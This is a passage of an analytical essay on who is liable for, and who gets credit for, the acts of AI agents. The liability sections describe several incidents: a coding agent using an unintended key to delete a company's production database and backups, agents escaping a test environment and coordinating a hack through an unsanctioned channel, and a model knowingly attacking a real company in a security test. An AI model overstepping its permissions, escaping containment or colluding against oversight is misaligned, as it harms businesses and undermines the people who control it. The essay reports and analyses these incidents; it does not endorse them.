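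### The deletion at PocketOS

A real case similar to the laboratory's occurred at PocketOS, where a coding agent used a stray access key to erase the live database and its backups. Two of the companies involved have published accounts of it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, described it the next day under the name lifeof_jer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent belonged to Cursor, a coding tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It erased the data with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Crane put much of the blame on two vendors. PocketOS had created the key for routine work on web domains, and Crane wrote that the company would never have stored it had it known the key could also delete live data.

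Abdelwahab's account on Railway's blog agrees on the essentials. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but when a program sent the same command directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately, with no such window. Railway has since given programs the same 48 hours. It also recovered the data. Until then, the best backup Crane had found was three months old. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively stopped some of the car rental businesses that relied on PocketOS.

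Suppose one of those businesses sues all four companies. It would face obstacles unrelated to the agent, since courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, and contracts between firms usually limit what they owe each other. Apart from those obstacles, would the agent's choice excuse anyone from liability?

Under a foreseeability test, an AI system's own choice probably doesn't relieve people of liability. Railway's 48-hour window shows that it expected people to delete volumes by mistake. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, so it expected that an agent might do damage. Cursor and Anthropic had a public warning from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Nobody foresaw that the agent would cause the damage by using a forgotten key, but the contractor in *Derdiarian* was liable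 even though it hadn't foreseen the driver's seizure.

Hart and Honoré's rule also leaves all four exposed to liability. The agent selected the command to fix a credential problem, which is very different from making an informed decision to wipe out a company's records. No human choice met the rule's conditions either. Anthropic could point to Cursor's decision to build on its model, and Railway could point to PocketOS's decision to leave a key in a file. Those decisions were free, but nobody made them to destroy data, and by Crane's account PocketOS didn't know what the key could do.

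The Restatement's rule is more selective because the rental business must identify what each company did wrong before anyone can tell whether the harm falls within the risk that made the conduct careless. The connection is easiest to see with Railway. If letting programs delete volumes instantly was careless, it was because a program might delete the wrong one. PocketOS's likely faults are leaving a powerful key where an agent could read it and keeping no recent backup elsewhere. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* also faults the company for running the agent against live infrastructure, although AI Incident Database's *Railway API* places the task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Cursor's fault depends on whether a reasonable toolmaker would have required approval for this kind of command.

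Anthropic is the hardest party to hold liable. It could foresee that its models would sometimes destroy things, but releasing a useful model isn't careless in itself. The rental business would need to show a more specific fault, such as that Anthropic knew the model tended to work around obstacles and either could have reduced that tendency or failed to mention it. If the business showed this, the deletion would fall within the risk that made Anthropic's conduct careless. The tests therefore give different results for Anthropic mainly because foreseeable harm isn't enough to establish fault.

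They would disagree more sharply if the agent had knowingly deleted live data. This could happen, since Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Hart and Honoré were writing about people, but if a court extended their rule to models, then the better a model met Watson's standard for attributability, the more easily the people who gave it the opportunity would escape liability, unless the court applied the decorator's exception. Under the Restatement's rule, the agent's knowledge would make little difference, because Railway and PocketOS ought to have guarded against wrongful deletions as well as mistaken ones. A defender of the split view therefore has good reason to prefer the Restatement's rule, because it excuses nobody who should have prevented the deletion, even if the deletion is attributable to the model.

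### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada made a cruder version of the argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022 its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required passengers to request the discount before flying, and it refused him the refund. Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

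Rivers rejected the argument in February 2024. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the company was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Air Canada would almost certainly have lost even if the chatbot had been a separate person working for it, because employers are liable when a clerk misinforms a customer. The case is also weak authority, since it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts. And because the chatbot only misstated a policy, Rivers could treat its words as the company's own, as the Munich court did in the Google case. It would be harder to treat an agent's break-in to another firm's network as the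 company's own act.

### The excuse that California barred

California has had a general rule on this since 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still raise any other defence, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and show that another person or entity was at fault.

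TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that under an earlier version of the bill, courts would refuse to hear any evidence about what an AI system had done, even where it bore on causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the April 2025 version, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove their whole case and defendants could still rebut it. The final Act contains a subsection that follows the opponents' list almost item by item.

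In the same analysis, the committee's staff wrote that there were no examples of defendants winning with this defence, though the Act itself makes no such finding. The only attempt they described was Air Canada's. So the legislature was acting in advance, and one of the bill's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, said it did not want to wait decades for courts to settle the question.

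The Act's effect depends on which test a court would otherwise have used. A laboratory in California can no longer argue that it isn't liable because the agent decided, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm. A good lawyer can recast much of the barred argument this way, by describing the agent's behaviour as so strange that no testing would have revealed it. The Act should make little difference under the Restatement's rule, which never depended on the agent's independence. It changes more under an extended version of Hart and Honoré's rule, because a judge can hardly accept that a model was so free and well informed that its choice relieves the people behind it of liability.

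A defendant might cite the words "person or entity" to ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the model itself. That would partly restore the excuse that the AI made its own choice, and the victim would never receive the model's share of the damages. A court should refuse, because this would defeat the purpose of the Act. But developers and deployers may certainly ask the jury to assign fault to each other.

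The Act prevents defendants from relying on the claim that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but takes no position on whether that claim is true. The committee's staff expressed the tool view when they wrote that people are responsible regardless of the autonomy of the "tools they use", but the enacted text makes no such claim. The text is therefore compatible with the split view.

The bill also gives victims no new grounds to sue. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported it, stressed that it wouldn't make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. The non-profit Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model law that combines a similar bar with strict liability for developers of the most advanced models when those models cause catastrophic harm. Another of the institute's drafts (2026) combines the bar with product liability, under which developers,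 distributors and deployers would share the damages according to what each contributed. It would also void contracts in which a developer shifts its liability to other businesses.

AB 316 also doesn't help when the later choice is a human's. If a criminal steals a model or strips out its safeguards and uses it in an attack, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm, because the Act doesn't bar that defence. The Institute for Law & AI warns that existing law may treat such deliberate misuse as an intervening cause that ends the developer's liability, which would leave victims with a claim against the attacker, who probably couldn't pay. The decorator's case suggests an answer, but it works only if the developer had a duty to secure the model, and the institute considers the extent of that duty unclear.

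### Acts that would be crimes

AB 316 applies when a plaintiff sues, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 looked more like crimes. In July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had hacked into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. METR's investigation found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack and that about 700 had carried it out, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

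*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified to the Senate on rogue AI, as saying that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But because the agents were AI systems, it is hard to find a defendant. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, and Justice Department guidance says prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not turn to the Act in its current form.

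Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, disagrees. Kajunju thinks only the company that suffered the first such incident could say it didn't know, and any company that keeps running such agents is acting knowingly. This argument has moral force, but knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing that one is doing so now. Running agents with only that general knowledge is closer to recklessness, and the Act punishes people who recklessly cause damage only if they gained access intentionally.

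Charging the company instead of its staff raises the same problem. A company can commit a crime through someone who acts for it, but according to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the company's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. Treating the developer as an accomplice is even harder because, as Just Security notes, aiding a crime typically requires acting with the purpose of seeing it succeed.

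The legal scholars Gervais and Nay think that courts could find the missing intent. As the law firm Jones Walker summarises their argument, judges have always inferred intent from conduct, and they already attribute it to companies, which have no minds. A court could therefore infer an intention from the agent's behaviour and hold the company responsible for it. That would bring the split view into criminal law, since the company would be punished for the model's intention. The analogy is imperfect because the intent that courts attribute to a company has usually been an employee's. Fining a company on this basis may be tolerable, since a fine is similar to other costs, but imprisoning an engineer for an intention that only the software had would not be.

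Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He is most clearly right about criminal law. In civil cases, victims can often sue for negligence. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm told senators that state tort law and the FTC's powers could do a good deal.

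In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, however, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that an AI agent will harm outsiders. A company that took every reasonable precaution has not been negligent, so a victim's negligence claim against it fails. The courier firm can't avoid liability by being careful itself, because the law attributes its driver's negligence to it. When an AI agent causes similar damage, the law recognises no negligent employee whose fault it could attribute to the company.

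### Bills in Congress and a directive in Europe

The proposals for filling these gaps disagree about whom to hold liable and how strictly. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says the law has not settled whether AI companies have a duty to stop their models from contributing to harm, or whether the people who instruct a model are also partly liable.

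| Measure | Who would be liable | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers in limited cases | Negligent design or warnings, a broken express warranty, or strict liability for a defective product | Senate bill from September 2025, referred to committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Knowledge for operators; for developers, a lack of reasonable safeguards | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
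| CLAIM Act | Developers | Liability even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft from October 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Strict liability for defective products | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Any bills that the present Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

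The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, begins with a finding that AI systems "shift decision-making power and responsibility away from humans to software-based systems", but it places liability on humans and their companies. Its definition of a product's "design" includes unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the product, so a developer could not easily argue that a surprising act fell outside its design. The victim would still have to show that the developer's failing or a defect in the product was a proximate cause of the harm. For a defective design, the victim would normally also have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Evidence of such an alternative might look like the two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic compared before choosing one.

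In the PocketOS case, the bill is least likely to reach PocketOS and Railway, the companies with the plainest faults under the Restatement's rule. The rental business would have to pursue them under state law. The bill covers financial losses, and both Anthropic and Cursor would count as developers. PocketOS would be a deployer, and a deployer is liable only if it substantially modifies the system, intentionally misuses it, or has to stand in for a developer that the victim can't reach or that can't pay. Leaving a key in a file meets none of these conditions. Railway's deletion command isn't AI in any ordinary sense, although a lawyer could argue that it fits the bill's broad definition. The bill is also unusual in having no separate claim for manufacturing defects, as the drug and device lawyer Bexis (2025) notes.

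The bill that Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October deals with hacking and would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Accounts of its standards differ. Before the announcement, Roll Call described a plan to hold companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. 葉 (2026) gives the fullest account in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a news report in Chinese. It says that operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. Accounts also differ on whether the bill has been introduced. Hawley's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, says that the senators announced the legislation, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should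 be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they had introduced it.

This bill comes closest to meeting Weil's concern. After the summer of 2026, a leading developer could hardly claim it had no reason to know what its agents could do. The bill would also punish people for their own failure to put safeguards in place, rather than for the agent's intentions. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Criminal law normally requires more than carelessness to imprison someone, so recklessness would be a safer standard for developers too.

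Representative Lori Trahan's draft, which Targeted News Service calls the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue them. The title reflects the split view by attributing the misconduct to the AI and the liability to someone else, though the name was probably chosen more for its acronym, CLAIM. Ohm had recommended strict liability for developers a week earlier. Strict liability deals directly with Hawthorne's problem, and since it concerns compensation, it doesn't require anyone to find the developer blameworthy. But it could make a developer pay for a deployer's missing backups unless the final text lets the developer recover a share.

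The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is already law, and member states must bring their national rules into line by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Its preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party's act contributed to the damage. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, courts must presume the point once the claimant shows that it is likely.

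Strict liability here still requires a defect, meaning that the product was not as safe as people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, though member states may withdraw that defence. The directive protects only individuals, and it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. PocketOS, its rental customers and the laboratory's client are businesses, so none of them could claim under it. Someone whose agent deleted their family photographs could ask the manufacturer for the cost of restoring them.

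## Who gets the credit when a model makes a discovery

Liability rules apply only when something goes wrong, so they don't help the laboratory decide who deserves praise if its agent finds the drug candidate. The director contributed one sentence on Monday, and the chemist read some logs. If the agent made the discovery, it is unclear what credit either of them has earned.

### Why praise is harder to earn than blame

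People who use AI may find it harder to earn praise than before, but just as easy to incur blame. *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to a difference in what credit and blame require. A person can deserve blame for a bad outcome she never intended if she was reckless or negligent. To deserve credit for a good outcome, she must have made some effort, shown some talent or sacrificed something. Generative AI lets people get good results with very little of any of these, but it doesn't excuse carelessness. Someone who publishes a machine-written article without checking it is at fault for its errors but deserves little credit for its good paragraphs.

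Part of this asymmetry comes from comparing different activities. We blame the careless publisher for failing to check the text, but deny her credit for writing it. Much of the difference disappears when we consider each activity separately. She deserves blame for checking badly and would have deserved credit for checking well. Since she didn't write the text, she deserves no credit for its elegant sentences and no blame as a stylist for its clumsy ones.

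A man who types one line asking for a convincing slander of his neighbour, and posts the result, deserves full blame for the slander. If he types one line asking for a cure for his neighbour's illness and by luck gets one, he deserves thanks for trying but little credit for the cure. Someone who intends harm and causes it is guilty even if it took them no skill. This was true long before AI, since a poisoner gets no lighter sentence for buying the poison ready-made, but it matters more often now because AI supplies the skill for many more things.

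The bonus and the profits from a patent can be assigned in the same way as costs. The laboratory pays for the agent's mistakes because it runs the risk for its own benefit. For the same reason, it has a fair claim to the money when the agent finds a molecule, even if nobody there invented anything. Praise for the discovery and blame for the mistakes can't be transferred in this way.

### When the user does some of the work

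The asymmetry is most convincing when the user does almost nothing. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) is a useful test because its author did a good deal and kept a record of it. The paper is about splitting a network in two by cutting the set of links with the smallest total weight. The algorithm can only query the total weight of the links between one group of points and all the others, and the author wanted to know how many queries it takes to prove that a cut has the smallest weight.

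Before using AI, the author had proved that roughly *n*^1.5 questions are enough for a network of *n* points in which every point is linked to every other. The author gave this proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which extended the bound to all networks, again by dividing the problem into two cases. Along the way, the model found a short way to certify the answer to a related problem about flows. Another part of the paper began when a colleague mentioned to the author that one of his own older algorithms also worked in this setting. The author wondered whether a new method could be built on it and asked the model to try. The model quickly wrote up the part that worked and identified what was still missing.

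This author deserves credit by Porsdam Mann and colleagues' own standard. The question, the special case and the suggestion of where to look all took skill. A supervisor who gave a student that much would normally be a co-author of the resulting paper, as would a student who had done what the model did. So the asymmetry applies to users who contribute little and weakens as they contribute more; it doesn't follow from the use of AI as such.

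Credit for checking is harder to settle than credit for direction, because the checker starts work after the idea exists. In mathematics, for example, Grigori Perelman posted a terse proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and several teams spent years writing out the details. Their books and papers earned them credit for verifying and explaining the proof, but not for discovering it.

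### Two hypotheses refuted

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. For decades, computer scientists built theories on the hypotheses that no method could be substantially faster than the textbook ones, whose running times grow as *n*² for 3SUM and *n*³ for shortest paths.

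*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses that October, with running times that grow as *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995. Even for a list of a trillion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 2% less than *n*², and the formula leaves out constants that the paper calls enormous. The savings therefore have no practical use yet, and credit is most of what anyone stands to gain from the result.

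The authors wrote on the first page that Claude "discovered the algorithm", and a few lines later they took full responsibility for the paper. They voluntarily accepted the credit–blame asymmetry, since they would be blamed for publishing the paper if it turned out to be wrong but could not be praised for its main idea.

Claude's part began when an Anthropic employee had an internal research model look into open problems in the theory of cryptography. One problem concerned constructions whose security depends on how hard it is to find a group of points in a network where the weights of the links between them add up to zero. Claude's task was to verify and improve these constructions, but it instead found a faster way to solve the problem they depend on. The session produced 16 million tokens, the word fragments models write in, without any human input.

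The laboratory's director at least asked for a drug candidate. The Anthropic employee asked for something close to the opposite of what came out, so the model's choices explain the subject of the discovery as well as the method. This makes Claude's claim to be the author unusually strong. (In a security test, the same readiness to depart from an assignment would be a cause for alarm.)

The algorithm mostly puts existing results to a new use. Researchers had shown that a fast method for a certain problem about triangles in networks would also give fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths. They offered this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. The triangle problem amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers and reading off only some of the entries in the result. In 1982 Don Coppersmith had published a fast way to compute all the entries through a branching tree of smaller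 calculations, starting from an identity of Arnold Schönhage's. The new idea was to skip every branch that isn't needed for any of the wanted entries. Those entries share enough branches that computing the pruned tree is faster than using the older methods.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams corrected Claude's proof and made discoveries of their own, though smaller ones. As Vassilevska Williams later described it, Claude reinvented things it could have cited, used algebra it didn't need, left out many citations and claimed only an algorithm that relied on random choices. The two researchers fixed these problems and removed the randomness. They also developed a stronger version of the algorithm, which answers questions that aren't given in advance, and used it to refute some further conjectures. After they had finished writing, an internal Anthropic model verified the main results in Lean, a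 language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

They had this opportunity because Anthropic chose them. The company shared the algorithm with them in September under a confidentiality agreement and offered compensation. Vassilevska Williams acknowledges that others could have written the paper, perhaps better, and that some colleagues were sad or angry that nobody had asked them. A company whose model makes a discovery can also decide who gets the first chance to earn credit for explaining it.

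### Twenty minutes with a student's notes

When Vassilevska Williams first read Claude's proof, she was angry with herself, because she recognised the approach. In 2019 three researchers had conjectured that, even with advance hints, no program can do certain matrix calculations much better than two obvious methods do. She was convinced they were wrong and had a simple plan for proving it. She tried the plan with one well-known family of identities and failed. Her doctoral student Shyan Akmal tried a few more and wrote up the attempts, and nobody had touched his notes since March 2023. Claude's proof followed the same plan but used the identity in Coppersmith's paper.

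She then ran an experiment with two Claude models that anyone can use, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. She gave them Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper containing the conjectures, and told them not to use the internet. She asked them to refute the conjectures by combining the approach in the notes with one of Coppersmith's two identities. Fable succeeded in just under 20 minutes and Opus in 27. A second prompt led both models to a fast algorithm for the triangle problem, which took Fable about 31 minutes and Opus about 45. Known results show that such an algorithm refutes the 3SUM and shortest paths hypotheses. Both models drew this conclusion when she asked them to, but doubted it because it seemed too good to be true.

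Without the notes, both models failed in all three of their attempts. In one attempt, Fable wrote that it didn't think a refutation existed along this route. Vassilevska Williams concluded that she and Akmal had been about an hour of Claude's work away from the result.

Both runs with the notes succeeded, and all six without them failed. Eight runs is a small sample, but the pattern is probably not due to chance. If the notes had made no difference, the two successes would have fallen on those two runs about once in 28 times. The failures also make it unlikely that the models had seen the published answer.

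It is less clear that the experiment shows how close people were to the discovery. The prompt told the models that the conjectures were false and which paper contained the right identity. Vassilevska Williams argues that this revealed nothing beyond the notes and a paper she already knew. But she knew many papers, and she and Akmal had not taken the step of picking that one. A harder test would give a model only the notes and let it look for an identity. The model might well pass, since there are few plausible candidates. Until somebody runs that test, a fair reading is that she and Akmal were one good choice and an hour of computing away from the discovery.

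Vassilevska Williams also makes the causal claim that Claude could only have found the proof because of the field's work and intuitions. This is clearly right about the published work. Without Coppersmith's algorithm and the chain of results about triangles, the proof could not have taken this form. However, these results are but-for causes, and every theorem has hundreds of them. Mathematicians normally acknowledge such results with citations, which Claude's version often lacked.

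Akmal's notes are another matter. They were unpublished, and there is no sign that the internal model ever saw them. If it didn't, they were not a cause of the actual proof at all, and the experiment even strengthens Claude's claim. Two capable models could not find the decisive plan in six attempts without help, while the internal model seems to have found it alone. (The plan might have leaked out through the many students who had heard about it, though nobody has shown that it did.)

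Scientists have occasionally received a share of the credit for unpublished work. Charles Darwin set out natural selection in an 1844 essay, and when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same theory in 1858, Darwin's friends had both men's work read at one meeting of the Linnean Society. Unlike Darwin's essay, Akmal's notes contained a plan and a record of failures, not the result itself, so they deserve a mention in its history but not a share of the credit.

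### Credit for the whole field

Vassilevska Williams takes the more radical view that credit for coming up with research is now shared across the entire field. Models draw on everybody's ideas at once without keeping track of where they came from. An author who uses one can't be sure what she contributed, because the model may have given her somebody else's idea without attribution. Readers can still judge whether a paper brings new understanding, so any credit left for individuals is for how they communicate. She has become reluctant to submit the 3SUM paper to STOC, a leading conference in the field.

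There is some evidence that models use earlier work without disclosing it. In October 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, quoted Álvaro Lozano-Robledo's complaint that people had to reverse engineer some examples Claude had found to learn that it had exploited work by Elkies and Klagsbrun. The Leiden Declaration, which 16 mathematicians published that year, responds to problems of this kind. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the declaration calls on researchers to disclose their use of AI and credit earlier work properly, and that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

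An episode in November also supports Vassilevska Williams, for a different reason. Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, which researchers had treated since the 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar, though Anthropic's proof gives a somewhat stronger bound. If two companies' models arrive at much the same argument within hours, the state of the field seems to explain the result better than either model's choices do. That weakens each model's claim to be the author but doesn't eliminate it, because human discoveries often come in pairs too, and we usually credit both discoverers.

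Shared credit should be a last resort. Lozano-Robledo could complain only because someone had identified particular people whose work the model drew on, and anyone can trace the 3SUM proof to Coppersmith and Schönhage. If everyone in the field gets an equal share, those whose ideas the model used get no more than those whose ideas it didn't use. Kiener similarly argued that too many people are answerable for what AI does, and he suggested that somebody volunteer to answer for it. Credit can't be settled that way, because volunteering doesn't make someone the discoverer.

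### What a signature tells the reader

Alman and Vassilevska Williams signed a paper about an algorithm they hadn't discovered. Two later papers handled the signature differently from each other, and each omits something the other includes.

The paper with human signatures is about minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the smallest total weight that connect all the points in a network. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The best earlier method without randomness fell short of this by a factor that stays below five for any network anyone could store, but removing that factor had been a major open problem for decades. Aaronson reports that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", by the model GPT-6.2 Astra,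 "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the proof carefully and then simplify and clarify it.

Aaronson adds that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent roughly two years on the same problem. She brought the effort, skill and sacrifice that credit is supposed to require, yet she gets no credit for the solution, so effort may be necessary for credit but is not sufficient.

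On 2 December, Anthropic posted a paper under Claude's name with a solution to the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a finite-dimensional space, every complex linear transformation leaves some line in place, which helps mathematicians break the transformation down into simpler pieces. The problem was whether something similar always holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Claude proved that it doesn't by constructing a counterexample. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the proof and improved its presentation. For an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, two Anthropic mathematicians had similarly validated a paper by Claude and written a short note on the proof for experts.

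An outside group, Go Check Yourself, has also checked the December result. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the group rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three separate proof checkers. The group also confirmed that the formal statement matched the famous problem and not an easier one, which the proof checkers couldn't verify. In this case, the software was a better guarantee of correctness than an author's reputation. Two human mathematicians had posted papers in 2023 claiming the opposite answer, and one of them was Per Enflo, who is famous for solving the corresponding problem for a wider class of spaces.

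| Result | Who had the main idea | Who checked it | Who signed | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM and shortest paths | An internal Claude model | The two authors, then a Claude model using Lean | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | The authors, who say so explicitly |
| Minimum spanning trees | GPT-6.2 Astra | The three authors | Khanna, Putterman and Song | The authors, by signing |
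| Invariant subspaces | An internal Claude model | Anthropic's researchers, proof checkers and outside auditors | Claude | Anthropic, by publishing |

Readers can tell from the signatures on the spanning tree paper whom to hold to account, but not who had the idea. From Claude's signature, they can tell only who had the idea. In both cases they have to find the rest in the text. The gap in Claude's paper is harder to tolerate, because a signature normally means that someone will correct or withdraw the paper if necessary and suffer some embarrassment for it. Anthropic can do that as a company, but the author line names no person who has agreed to.

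Proof checkers make it less urgent, but no less necessary, for someone to vouch for the paper. They establish that the theorem is true, but readers still depend on somebody's word that the idea is new, that the paper cites the people it should, and that the company's account of how the model found the proof is honest.

### Why journals refuse AI authors

Most journals would not publish a paper under Claude's name. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many journals follow, said in 2023 that AI tools can't be authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". In January of that year, arXiv, where mathematicians usually post papers first, also told people not to list AI tools as authors and reminded them that everyone who signs a paper takes responsibility for all of it, however they produced it. Anthropic avoided such rules by posting Claude's paper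 in its own online repository. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians are now wrestling with questions such as whether an AI can be a paper's co-author, or even its sole author.

Medical journals have the most detailed standard. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires an author to meet all of four conditions:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work;
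- a part in drafting it or reviewing its intellectual content;
- approval of the final version;
- agreement to be accountable for every aspect of it.

Neither COPE nor the ICMJE wrote its rules for a paper like the one on spanning trees. GPT-6.2 Astra fails the last condition, and on a strict reading the three people who signed the paper fail the first, since they say the main ideas weren't theirs. The paper would then have no author, just as Thaler's picture has none in copyright law. Computer scientists don't follow the ICMJE, and a sympathetic editor would find a way to count the simplifying as a contribution. Still, the example shows that the rules depend on the same person having the idea and answering for it.

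### Levy's challenge

The assumption that every author can answer for a paper was failing before AI. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees with COPE that an AI can't answer for a paper but argues that many human authors can't either. Large medical studies are often "radically collaborative". A statistician may understand the analysis but barely understand the hypothesis, and a doctor who runs one site of a trial may be unable to comment on the rest. Sometimes not even the lead author can vouch for everything, yet journals list all these people as authors. Models already do things that would earn a human authorship on some papers, such as raising objections to an argument and then rebutting them.

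Levy describes three options for journals. They could drop the requirement of responsibility and list everyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution, in which case some AI systems should already be authors. They could enforce the requirement strictly and give contributors who don't meet it a lesser status, "authorship-lite". This would exclude AI systems but also a great many people, and the most collaborative papers might have no full authors. Or they could require each author to answer only for their own part. Levy thinks this would change current practice least, because most human authors would qualify and AI systems still would not.

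Levy too quickly dismisses a weaker reading of the ICMJE's fourth condition. On this reading, authors needn't be able to answer every question themselves but must make sure that somebody investigates it. Levy objects that this is too easy, since a research coordinator who had no part in the research could do it. But the four conditions apply together, and the coordinator would fail the first. The fourth condition is still useful on this reading, because it excludes models while most human co-authors could meet it. A model can look into a question when someone asks, but nobody can hold it to a promise to do so in five years, when its developer may have retired it.

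Levy also says little about why an AI couldn't answer for its own part of a paper, and in mathematics it nearly can. When the laboratory asks its agent why it deleted a folder, the answer may not describe what really led to the deletion. But when a mathematician asks Claude why a step in a proof holds, people can check whether the answer is a valid argument, and it doesn't matter how Claude came up with the step. Claude still can't lose its reputation, return a grant or owe anyone a correction, so a lack of accountability is a better reason than a lack of answerability for excluding AI systems from authorship. COPE's statement adds a similar reason, which is that AI tools can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright because they aren't legal entities.

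If that is the reason, it concerns who can take responsibility for a paper and doesn't show who had the idea. A journal can require an accountable human without implying that the human made the discovery.

### Discoverer, verifier, guarantor

One way to separate causal credit from accountability in publishing is to replace the single list of authors with three labels. The discoverer is whoever had the main idea. The verifier is whoever established that it is correct. The guarantor is whoever answers for the paper and must correct it if it is wrong. A model could be the discoverer and software could do much of the verifying, but the guarantor would have to be a person or an organisation.

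Journals already have most of what they would need to separate credit from accountability. Many ask authors to say who did what, using a standard set of 14 roles that includes conceptualisation and validation. The notes to Levy's own article state that he is its sole author and is responsible for the content "as guarantor".

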